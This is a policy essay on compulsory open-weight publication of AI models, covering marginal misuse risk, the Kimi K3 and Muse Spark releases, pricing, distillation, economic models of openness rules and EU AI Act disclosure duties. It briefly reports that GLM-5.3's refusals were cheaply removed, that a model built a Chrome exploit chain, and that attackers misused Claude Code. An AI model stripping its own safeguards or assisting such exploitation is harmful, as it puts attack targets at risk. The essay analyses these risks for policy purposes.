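Someone who wants to attack a company has options besides GLM-5.3. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that the right measure is marginal risk, which is the expected harm if a developer publishes a model minus the expected harm if it doesn't. They found that the research at the time was insufficient to estimate marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

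*H*₀ is well above zero. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that security researchers can already find many of the same flaws as Mythos without using such models. People misuse closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in attacks on about 30 organisations. But Anthropic could see what the group was doing, ban its accounts and warn the targets. No developer could have done this if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

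Skilled attackers also gain less than unskilled or busy ones. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits with 20 minutes of human attention. Vonk reports that the run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. An expert could have done the same work by hand, but not on hundreds of targets in a week.

Similar open models lower the marginal risk further, though a developer can take this argument too far. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 24.4% in Z.ai's tests. Kimi K3, released in July, scored 32%, according to CAISI, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot could have said that Kimi K3 added little risk beyond that of GLM-5.2. If every developer compares its model only with the previous open one, each increase in risk can look tolerable while the total grows quickly. A better approach is to estimate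 how much later a similar open model would have appeared anyway. If the answer is three months, the release gives both attackers and defenders three extra months to use the model.

A duty to publish would change this calculation most for the strongest models. No open model came close to Mythos Preview in April, so *H*₀ was low and marginal risk was at its highest. If the law had required Anthropic to publish the weights then, attackers would have received the model on the same day as the defenders in Project Glasswing. Many defenders outside the project would also have benefited from access, but all defenders would have had to find and repair flaws while attackers searched for the same ones. A duty would also have removed OpenAI's reason for testing gpt-oss before release, since the results could not have changed whether it was released.

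A legislature could delay compulsory publication, for example until six months after a model's release. Attackers would then get the strongest models at about the time comparable open ones arrive now, so the added danger might be small at first. It would probably grow, because other developers could train the published models further, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, and so surpass today's open models sooner. The delay would also weaken the argument that publication helps auditing, because outsiders would receive the weights six months after customers had started using the model, when its developer might already have replaced it. Auditors with confidential access could examine the model before release.

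## Kimi K3, Muse Spark and the effect of open release on competition

Competitors can also use a developer's published weights, either to sell access to the model or to train it further. In 2026 Moonshot accepted that risk and published Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far, while Meta, long the best-known American publisher of weights, launched Muse Spark as a closed model. By the autumn the two companies' approaches were less different, because Moonshot was asking large hosts to negotiate terms and Meta had published the weights of a version of Muse Spark.

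### Moonshot's reasons for publishing K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 17 July and published its weights ten days later. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot said it wanted to speed up the spread of advanced AI and promote research, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

Moonshot also had a commercial reason to publish the weights, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Three days after the announcement, Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers. American export controls limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights lets Moonshot draw on other companies' capacity while still selling subscriptions and API access itself. The shortage can't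 be the whole explanation, because Moonshot could have licensed K3 privately to a few cloud companies, as some closed developers do. Chan adds that wide adoption increases a young company's influence.

Kimi K3's licence gives Moonshot a way to earn money from other companies that host the model. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) compares it with the licence for the earlier Kimi K2, which only required very large products to display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year. A large cloud company therefore needs an agreement, but a start-up that builds an accounting app on K3 doesn't.

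The newsletter Interconnected describes this as a way to keep the benefits of open weights and still collect some revenue from hosts. Alibaba had tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud instead. But the K3 licence also makes an American ban easier, because the US government could prohibit hosts from signing a contract with Moonshot, and there would be no such dealings to prohibit if they only downloaded a file.

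### Meta's closed launch and later release

Meta launched Muse Spark on its own app and website on 8 April and offered an API preview to selected partners. Kahn (2026) notes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that this made Muse Spark even more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives no reason for withholding the weights. It describes the model as "purpose-built for Meta's products" and says Meta hopes to open-source future versions.

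Money was probably part of the reason. Reviewers had panned Meta's previous model, Llama 4, and the company responded by spending $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI and committing hundreds of billions to computing infrastructure. In 2024 Zuckerberg had argued that Meta could release its models openly because it didn't depend on selling access to them. By October 2026 Meta was selling access to a newer model, Muse Wonder, at the same price as Claude Opus 5.5, so it had more to lose if other companies hosted its models.

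Safety may also have mattered. In a risk report on Muse Spark, Meta (2026) concluded that its safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI". That conclusion doesn't automatically cover a copy that users can run without those safeguards.

On 10 August, Zuckerberg promised a partial return to open weights in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, writing that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that its new AI division was running. The essay argues that the safest future is one in which many people and companies hold powerful AI and check one another. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, under a permissive licence.

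The larger release came on 15 October, so Meta had delayed publishing Muse Spark for about six months. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights and extra safety training to account for the risks of open release. The model's licence has "limited commercial terms", which Meta says let many developers use it for free. Zuckerberg's promise covered only "some" models, so Meta can still keep others closed.

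### Rival hosts and prices

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can host the model without paying to train it. They need to charge only enough to cover its running cost and make a profit. Customers can switch hosts while keeping the same model, so they don't have to rewrite their prompts or test a new model's behaviour. In theory, competition between hosts drives the price down towards the running cost, and the developer has to earn its money elsewhere.

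The release of K3's weights gave customers a choice of supplier but did not immediately lower the price. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven hosts offered the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many providers. Willison found that most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. K3 had more demand than Moonshot could serve, and a host whose servers are full gains nothing by cutting its price. The model also needs expensive hardware, and large hosts may have to share their revenue with Moonshot.

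The price fell in October, when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it cost a third less than K3 and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 or Muse Wonder. The last column of the table gives the cost of having a model read a million tokens and write 200,000.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
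|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 | $6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $10 | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, faster version | $4 | $20 | $8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder | $4 | $20 | $8 |

K3.1 Pro was also much better than K3, scoring 55 against K3's 44 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot had good reason to cut its price, because DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which also publish weights, still charged less. Moonshot again delayed the weights, this time by about a week and a half. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their publication on 5 November.

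American developers may have responded to K3 too. *Moonshot AI推出全球最大開源權重模型 Kimi K3* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, relays an analysis that some of them had lowered prices or changed their free allowances, but it names no company. The article appeared two days after Moonshot announced K3 and eight days before anyone could download it. Any effect that early must have come from a strong, low-priced new competitor, and a closed model could have had the same effect.

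Publishing the weights mainly makes low prices harder to reverse. If Moonshot doubles its price or closes down, small hosts can keep selling K3 and customers with enough hardware can run their own copies. Large hosts offer less protection, because the licence lets Moonshot negotiate with them individually.

### Why customers paid more for closed models

Cheap open models can put pressure on closed developers only if customers are willing to use them. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied prices and usage on OpenRouter, which handled just under 1% of the market for running language models. According to MIT Sloan's summary, open models achieved about 90% of the performance of closed ones on release, soon narrowed the gap and cost 87% less to run, yet closed models processed nearly 80% of the tokens.

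Nagle and Yue estimate that better use of open models would save customers about $25 billion a year, but some of that money probably buys quality that tests don't measure. The Interconnects newsletter article *What comes next with open models* suggests that many advantages of the best closed models don't show up on public benchmarks. Average scores can also hide advantages that benchmarks do measure. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on extended coding but scored 38.1 to Astra's 68.1 on a scientific computing test, so a physics laboratory might sensibly pay more for Astra.

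Other customers may stay with a closed model because switching takes work, or because they don't know that a cheaper model would meet their needs. Some distrust the alternatives. James Landay of Stanford told Krywko that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they can't fully examine.

Usage has since shifted toward open-weight models. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that they processed 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter that went to named open or closed models. Tunguz is an investor and the figure comes from a single snapshot, but the rise from about 20% is too large to dismiss.

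A share of tokens is not a share of spending, however. If open models still cost 87% less, then for every dollar that a closed token costs, an open one costs 13 cents. Open models' share of spending would be

(0.691 × 0.13) / (0.691 × 0.13 + 0.309 × 1) ≈ 0.23.

Closed developers would still receive about 77% of spending. If the average discount were only 50%, as it is for K3.1 Pro against Opus 5.5, open models would receive about 53%. Usage has clearly changed, but that doesn't show that open models earn most of the revenue.

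OpenRouter is also an unusual market because its customers can change models more easily than, for example, a bank with a yearly contract. Open models may therefore have a smaller share elsewhere. But OpenRouter doesn't count people who run models on their own machines, nearly all of whom use open weights.

### What stays concentrated

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, examined whether open weights help competition. It recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them, but cautioned that published weights can make a market look more competitive than it is. A newcomer with a free model still needs computing power, data and a way to reach customers.

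The 2026 releases illustrate all three problems. K3 is free to download, but few organisations own machines that can run it. Meta says Muse Spark Open is small enough for a desktop, meaning two top-end Mac Studios with a combined terabyte of memory. Neither company offered the training data in its announcement, and a rival would need that data to build a comparable model from scratch. Meta can also offer its models to billions of people through WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and downloading Muse Spark Open doesn't give anyone else access to those users.

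Ownership can also make competition look stronger than it is. According to 蕃新聞, Alibaba and Tencent hold shares in Moonshot, which develops Kimi. Alibaba also develops Qwen, so it partly owns one of its competitors. The two companies may still compete hard, but the number of open models is a poor measure of how many independent companies develop them.

Interconnects forecasts that the leading closed developers will become an oligopoly like today's cloud market, while open models will create more value in total but spread the revenue across many companies. If this plausible forecast is right, open weights would increase competition in running models and building products on them, but only a few companies would be able to afford to train the best models. Compulsory openness would not directly reduce the cost of training.

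### Whether release discourages investment

Developers' main economic objection to publishing a model's weights is that they might never recover the cost of training it. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model, and a typical job costs $4 to run. If it charges $8, it recovers its money after 250 million jobs. If rival hosts push the price down to $5, it needs a billion jobs, and many of its customers will have gone to the rivals. A company that expects this may not train the model at all. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned after K3's announcement that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

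Moonshot's fundraising doesn't fit that prediction. 蕃新聞, citing a June Bloomberg report, says Moonshot was seeking up to $2 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion, in what would be its third large round in six months. Investors knew the company published its models, but they may have expected it to start charging hosts, as it did with K3, or to keep a later model closed.

Some investors in other Chinese developers were alarmed. *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达*, from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reports that shares in Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, fell 28% on the day of K3's launch and 20% on the next trading day, a combined loss of about 42%. MiniMax shares fell 16% on the first day. The article attributes the falls to investors realising how briefly any model company keeps its lead. Z.ai and its shareholders lost a great deal, but customers gained a better model and competition didn't suffer.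 Z.ai also kept investing, since it announced GLM-5.3 four weeks later.

None of this shows what companies would have spent if nobody published weights. The worry that compulsory openness would reduce investment is better founded for the long run. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate why developers choose to be open. They found that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs over the same period. Developers who publish voluntarily are presumably counting on later gains. A legal duty would also apply to developers who don't expect such gains, and they are the ones most likely to spend less on training.

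A developer's other income therefore matters. Meta can pay for its models with advertising revenue. Moonshot earns money from subscriptions, its API and its agreements with hosts, though a law requiring publication on unrestricted terms would end those agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling access to their models, so a duty to publish would hurt them most. Economists have modelled how such rules might change investment, but the market evidence doesn't yet settle the question.

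### The distillation dispute

A closed developer can lose part of its lead even if nobody sees its weights. A rival can distil the developer's model using only its answers to a large number of prompts, and the developer sells answers to every customer.

Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distillation earlier in 2026, and the Trump administration promised to crack down on Chinese companies that do it (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, but distillation is not in itself illegal.

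Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Blocking distillation would restore much of the American lead if the official is right, but otherwise Chinese developers would soon catch up by other means.

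Zuckerberg defended distillation in the August essay, writing that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and that all models derive from human knowledge. Closed developers find it awkward to object to copying when they trained their own models on other people's writing. But the principle is too broad, because a customer who has agreed not to use a model's answers to train a competitor is in a different position from someone who reads a public web page. Meta also has an interest in defending distillation, since it has struggled to keep up with the companies whose models it might want to learn from. Two weeks before the essay, it had signed the open letter, which supports targeted measures against unlawful distillation.

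Distillation may be getting less effective. Interconnects explains that a rival could once train directly on a model's complete answers. For coding agents, the most valuable training materials are now the simulated tasks an agent practises on and the prompts that start it working. Customers never see these, so they are much easier to keep secret than answers.

A rival that gets the weights starts from a far better position, because it can train the finished model further instead of imitating its answers. K3.1 Pro, like GLM-5.3, shows how much further training can add. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Artificial Analysis gave K3 13% and K3.1 Pro 67%. Moonshot made this improvement itself, but a rival could have started from the weights Moonshot published in July. A duty to publish would therefore harm a leading developer much more than distillation does now,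 even though keeping weights secret only partly protects its lead.

That would hurt the developer, and perhaps the United States if the rival is Chinese, but customers would gain as long as someone still paid to train better models. The American accusations are mostly about the country's lead in AI and don't show that distillation makes the market less competitive.

Measures against distillation can also hinder audits. A closed developer can hide output probabilities and the model's written reasoning, and block accounts that send suspiciously large numbers of prompts. Auditors want this information and send prompts in bulk, so they will increasingly need special permission from the developer.

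## Two economic models of openness rules

Moonshot and Meta both chose to publish weights, so neither case shows how a developer would behave if the law required it. Economists have tried to work this out with mathematical models called games, in which each company does whatever earns it the most. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a law that requires a developer to be fully open. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines a milder law that penalises developers below a set level of openness.

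Neither game can settle whether a duty to publish would stop companies from paying for expensive training, because in both games the AI model already exists. The developer decides how much of it to disclose, and another company decides how much work to put into adapting it.

### A developer, its customer and a later rival

Xu and colleagues describe a game with three companies and two periods. In the first period, an established developer sells access to its AI model to a customer, such as a company that makes an accounting assistant. The customer adapts the model for its own users. In the second period, a rival developer offers a model of similar ability, and the customer chooses between the two.

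| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's main example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | What the customer earns from each unit of use | 5 |
| *c* | How costly it is to adapt a model | 1 |
| *w* | The licence fee per unit of use | 2.5 (high) or 0.5 (low) |
| η | How open the model is | 0 to 1.5 |
| *k* | How strongly experience with a model lowers the cost of adapting it again | Varies |

Openness here includes documentation, tools, stable interfaces and the right to modify the model, as well as the weights, because all of these make the model cheaper to adapt. A developer can be fairly open and still charge for a hosted service, as Alibaba does with some of its Qwen models.

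The customer chooses how much effort, *Q*, to put into adapting the model. A better application attracts more use, and the units are such that *Q* units of effort bring *Q* units of use. The customer's profit in the first period is

(θ − *w*₁)*Q*₁ − *cQ*₁² / (1 + η₁).

The first part is its income after paying the fee. The second is the cost of adaptation, which grows with the square of the effort and shrinks as the model becomes more open. The customer keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, so

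*Q*₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − *w*₁) / 2*c*.

A lower fee and a more open model therefore both lead to more effort.

Openness also helps the rival, because the customer can reuse published tools and design information when it adapts the rival's model. Experience helps the established developer. After a period of use, the customer's staff know how the developer's model tends to fail and how to test it, and in the basic game none of this knowledge helps with the rival's model. Both developers charge the low fee and are fully open in the second period, so the customer only has to compare these two advantages. It stays with the established developer if

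*kQ*₁ ≥ η₁.

### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

This condition leaves the developer with three plans worth considering. Under Harvest, it is fully open and charges the high fee, knowing that the customer will leave. Under Defend, it also charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the customer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee. The customer then uses the model more and gains more experience with it, so the developer can be more open without losing the customer.

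The table applies the formulas to the main example with *k* = 0.26.

| Plan | First-period fee | First-period openness | Supplier in the second period | Developer's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | Rival | 7.8 |
| Defend | 2.5 | 0.48 | Developer | 8.8 |
| Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | Developer | 9.5 |

Dominate earns the most here, but the ranking can change with *k*. The developer chooses Harvest when *k* is at most 0.192, Defend from there to about 0.237, and Dominate above that. Openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.32 at the switch to Defend, because keeping the customer is now worth giving up some income. It rises to about 1.14 at the switch to Dominate. A developer may therefore publish a lot because it expects to lose its customers anyway, or because it is confident of keeping them.

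### How a duty to be open can backfire

Suppose a law now requires full openness, so that η₁ = 1.5. At *k* = 0.26, the developer would otherwise have chosen Dominate, and the customer's first-period effort would have been

*Q*₁ = (1 + 1.41)(5 − 0.5) / 2 ≈ 5.42.

The developer could obey the law and keep its low fee. Effort would then be 5.625, and the customer's experience would be worth 0.26 × 5.625 ≈ 1.46. That is slightly less than the 1.5 the rival gains from openness, so the customer would leave and the developer would have earned only 2.8. With the high fee it also loses the customer but earns 7.8. It therefore charges the high fee, and effort becomes

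*Q*₁ = (1 + 1.5)(5 − 2.5) / 2 = 3.125.

First-period effort falls by 42% even though the model is more open. The developer offered a low introductory fee because it expected the customer to stay, and it withdraws the offer once it can no longer expect that.

In the second period the customer gains, because the rival's model is now cheaper to adapt, and effort rises from 13.55 to 14.06. Xu and colleagues measure welfare as the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users. By their formulas, welfare falls from 29.6 to 16.6 in the first period and rises from 129.1 to 137.5 in the second. The total falls about 3%, from 158.7 to 154.2, which is the kind of loss they call an "openness trap".

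Their Proposition 2 states the effect of the duty for every value of *k* they study:

- If the developer would have chosen Harvest, welfare doesn't change, because the developer was already fully open.
- If it would have chosen Defend, welfare rises. The developer charges the same fees as before, and greater openness increases effort in both periods.
- If it would have chosen Dominate, welfare falls if and only if *k* is above a threshold, *k*_W.

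In the example, *k*_W is about 0.257. At *k* = 0.24 the developer still withdraws its low fee, and first-period effort falls from 4.89 to 3.125. But the second-period gain is larger than the first-period loss, so total welfare rises from 133.8 to 154.2.

The range of *k* that Xu and colleagues study ends at about 0.267, so the duty lowers welfare in less than 4% of it. Just above that limit, the developer could keep its customer with the low fee and full openness, so it would choose both without being required to. The numbers are illustrative, so they can't show how common the trap is in real markets. Anyone who cites the paper against compulsory openness therefore needs evidence that a real market falls within the harmful range, which Xu and colleagues don't provide.

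### When the trap disappears

Xu and colleagues test their result by relaxing several assumptions. The result weakens most when some of the customer's experience also helps with the rival's model. This carried-over experience has its own coefficient, which works like *k*. With the main example's other values, the trap disappears once that coefficient exceeds about 0.0048, which is less than 2% as large as the values of *k* at which the trap occurs. The customer then loses less by switching and is harder for the developer to keep.

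The trap also disappears if published material is less useful for adapting the rival's model. In the main example, the trap can occur only if this benefit is more than two thirds as strong as Xu and colleagues first assume. When the benefit is between two ninths and two thirds as strong, the developer sometimes restricts openness, but forcing it to open up never reduces welfare. Evidence that a company is holding back information therefore doesn't show that a duty to disclose would do harm.

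The customer's ordinary running costs can also change whether the duty raises or lowers welfare. In a version with a high fee of 2.25 and *k* = 0.26, the duty lowers welfare if the customer has no other costs, but raises it if each unit of use also costs the customer 0.25, a twentieth of what the customer earns from that unit.

In the basic game, the rival always enters the market. If entry is expensive, the developer can disclose so little that entering would be unprofitable, then charge the high fee in the second period because the customer has no alternative. In the main example, this happens when entry costs between about 2.8 and 7.0. A duty to be open then brings in the rival and raises welfare, even after subtracting the cost of entry. When entry costs less than this range, the duty can do slightly more harm than in the basic game, because the rival now pays to enter a market it would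 otherwise have stayed out of.

A more serious problem for open-weight models is that, in the game, the customer can get the established developer's model only from that developer. Xu and colleagues leave out customers who run the weights themselves and companies that host other developers' models. If a law required developers to publish weights on unrestricted terms, a customer facing a fee of 2.5 could download the model or find a cheaper host. The developer might then be unable to raise its fee, and the trap depends on that increase. The game fits a duty to publish documentation and tools for a hosted model better than it fits a duty to publish weights. Losing the power to charge could still discourage the developer from training its next model, but that is a separate objection outside this game.

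The effect of openness also depends on who receives the information. Under openness, the developer loses its customer only because the customer can reuse published material with a rival's model. If the developer showed the same material to a regulator in confidence, the rival would not necessarily benefit, and the developer might keep its low fee. This seems to favour confidential audits, but Xu and colleagues caution that their work "does not establish that confidential disclosure prevents the openness trap". A comparison would also have to consider leaks, compliance costs and how well each approach achieves oversight.

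Their measure of welfare leaves out the safety benefits of openness and the cost of complying with the law. A duty that lowered welfare by 3% in the example could still be worthwhile if outsiders used the disclosures to prevent a serious accident.

It also leaves out misuse, which would count against publication. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) includes misuse in a welfare model that compares four ways to release an AI model. Under the paper's main assumptions, the best is a "defender-first window" of about 1.7 years. Open weights with safeguards are a close second, followed by controlled access and then weights with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. The high ranking of safeguarded weights depends on the safeguards lasting, and GLM-5.3's refusals took few resources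 to remove.

### Rewarding openness with an exemption

A government can also encourage openness by exempting open models from some of its rules, as the European Union does. Qiu and colleagues examine how a developer might respond. In their game, a developer makes a model and a specialist firm fine-tunes it for a particular field. A regulator sets a threshold *T* on a scale of openness from 0 to 1. The developer chooses its model's openness, ω, and is exempt if ω is at least *T*. Otherwise it has to comply with rules that cost it a penalty *p*.

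The developer's cost is

α₀ω + *h*α₁(1 − ω) + *p* (the last only if ω < *T*),

where α₀ is the model's initial performance, α₁ is its performance after fine-tuning and *h* is the hosting cost per unit of performance.

- α₀ω is the cost of documenting the model and releasing it safely, which is higher for a more capable or more open model.
- *h*α₁(1 − ω) is the cost of running the model on the developer's servers. A more open model shifts this cost to the specialist.
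- *p* is the cost of the rules. It disappears all at once at the threshold, so the developer gets no relief for going part of the way.

The two companies bargain over the developer's share of the revenue, but the developer can collect that share only to the extent that the model stays closed. For the open part, it gets a smaller benefit from improved reputation.

Qiu and colleagues give an example with a weak model, whose initial performance is 0.1. The regulator sets a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05.

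| | No rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Almost 0 | 0.6 |
| Performance after fine-tuning | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Specialist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 |

Both companies gain, though the developer would not have opened the model without the rule. The specialist can now improve the model a great deal, so there is more revenue to divide. The prospect of the penalty also raises the developer's negotiated share from 53% to 97%. Because that share applies only to the closed 40% of the model, the developer receives about 39% of the revenue. If it kept the model closed on these terms, it would earn 0.092 before the penalty and 0.042 after it, less than the 0.058 it gets by opening the model.

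The result is different for a strong model, with an initial performance of 1. Without any rule, each company earns about 0.49. The model already sells well, so fine-tuning adds little compared with the income the developer gives up by opening it. A rule can still make the developer open the model, but then the specialist gains and the developer loses. The penalty also has to be larger. A penalty of 0.05 is about as much as the developer of the weak model earns in total, but only a tenth of what the developer of the strong model earns, so the strong model's developer may well prefer to pay it.

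If the threshold is too demanding relative to the penalty, the developer pays the penalty and keeps the model closed, so the rule costs money without making anything more open. If the threshold and penalty are both very high, the developer withdraws the model. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the rule to the model's performance. At low performance, a well-chosen rule can benefit both companies, whereas at high performance it can at best move money from the developer to the specialist. In the conference version, *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), the best range of thresholds also depends on performance.

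Qiu and colleagues also derive a formula for the penalty at which a developer is indifferent between paying and opening up:

*p* = *T*(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − *h*)α₁,

where δ is the developer's bargained share and ε is its gain in reputation. A regulator shouldn't use this formula as it stands. It assumes that the model performs equally well after fine-tuning whether it is open or closed, but in the game nobody can fine-tune a fully closed model. For the weak model above, the formula gives about 0.195, yet a penalty of 0.05 was enough. Comparing the developer's two payoffs directly, with its share held at 97%, gives about 0.034.

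### Which assumptions can be checked

The trap depends on customers learning a great deal from using one model and being able to apply almost none of it to another. Xu and colleagues propose an experiment to measure this. Researchers would randomly assign similar teams different amounts of practice with one developer's model, then have them adapt either that model or a rival's to the same standard. Suppose teams without practice spend $10,000 adapting the first developer's model and practised teams spend $8,000. Then *kQ*₁ is 10,000/8,000 − 1 = 0.25. The same calculation for the rival's model shows how much of the experience carries over.

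In the main example, the trap occurs only if experience reduces the cost of the next adaptation by about 58% to 60% and almost none of that saving carries over to other models. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Xu and colleagues cite a survey of 100 chief information officers which reported that investment in prompts, guardrails and agent workflows can make switching more expensive. They also describe LlamaFactory, a tool that fine-tunes more than 100 models with shared code, so at least some work carries over.

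The evidence from customers' behaviour is also mixed. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) infers substantial switching costs from users' willingness to pay several times the price of open models for closed ones, but notes that some American firms have moved work to Chinese open models. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), the balance between open and closed models in one marketplace shifts with their relative prices and abilities. These figures can't measure *k*, since a customer may stay with a model simply because it is better.

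The Dominate plan also requires a low fee to attract much more use. In the main example, cutting the high fee by 10% raises use by 10% if openness stays the same. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. More expensive models are often better, so this comparison probably understates how customers would respond if one developer cut its price. If customers are that insensitive to price, an introductory discount would build little experience, and developers would have less reason to offer one.

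Evidence from Hugging Face suggests that Xu and colleagues leave out an important benefit of openness to developers. In their game, only the customer learns from using the model. Jamison and Yu estimate that developers publish models largely because learning from the people who build on them helps improve the next model. If so, compulsory openness would burden developers less than the game implies, at least those who can use what they learn.

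The game of Qiu and colleagues is harder to test, because its performance scale has no real unit. The best rule depends on a model's place on that scale, but a regulator couldn't tell whether a given model counts as 0.1 or 1. The paper's prediction that developers keep stronger models closed is easier to check. Qiu and colleagues support it with test scores for models released up to 2024, but their data count Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, which anyone can download, as closed. Kimi K3 is a more recent exception, because Moonshot published its weights even though it came close to the best closed models. The game may still help explain that decision, because openness moves hosting costs to other companies and Moonshot was short of computing capacity.

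## What European and American rules require developers to disclose

No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires AI developers to publish their models' weights, and no serious bill in either place appears to propose it. Legislators have required developers to publish documents about their models or to give officials and auditors confidential access. Since January 2026, for example, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced in Congress in 2023, also concerned information about models and their training data.

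### Documents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets rules for "general-purpose AI models", which include large language models. They apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Article 53 requires a policy on complying with copyright law and three sets of information:

| Information | Who receives it | Main contents | Does it cover open-source models? |
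|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The AI Office (part of the European Commission) and national authorities, on request | Design, number of weights, training method, data sources, computing power, test results | Only those with "systemic risk" |
| Information for downstream firms | Companies that build the model into their products | What the model can and can't do, how to integrate it, the type and origin of its data | Only those with "systemic risk" |
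| Summary of training content | Everyone | Main sources of training data | Yes |

The Commission's template for the public summary requires developers to name the large public datasets they used and describe private ones in general terms. They must also list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer.

A summary of the training data contains much less information than the data itself. A researcher studying the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 could use one to learn whether a Chinese state news site was among the main sources, but it wouldn't include the example answers used in fine-tuning.

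### When openness earns an exemption

A developer doesn't have to prepare the first two sets of information if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

Many open-weight models don't meet these conditions. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence fails if, for instance, it limits users to research or requires a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. Kimi K3's licence would probably fail, because it requires large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot.

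The exemption also disappears for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for a standard language model is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens.

A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. Its developer could try to persuade the Commission that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

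Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, even if they publish the weights. The Act's preamble gives a good reason to insist on compliance before an open release: a developer may find it harder to fix problems afterwards.

The exemption therefore rewards openness mainly among weaker models, which roughly fits the advice that Qiu, Laufer and colleagues drew from their economic model. The exemption does less to control what happens after release. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals, as Anthropic did cheaply, would take far less compute than that, so a company that did so would normally not take on those duties.

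### What the Commission and outside evaluators can inspect

Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can ask for access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92 doesn't mention weights, but its wording seems broad enough to include white-box access on the developer's own servers.

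A developer can withhold trade secrets from the firms that build on its model, but it can't refuse to give the Commission information only because it is a trade secret. The officials and experts must ask only for what they strictly need and keep what they learn confidential.

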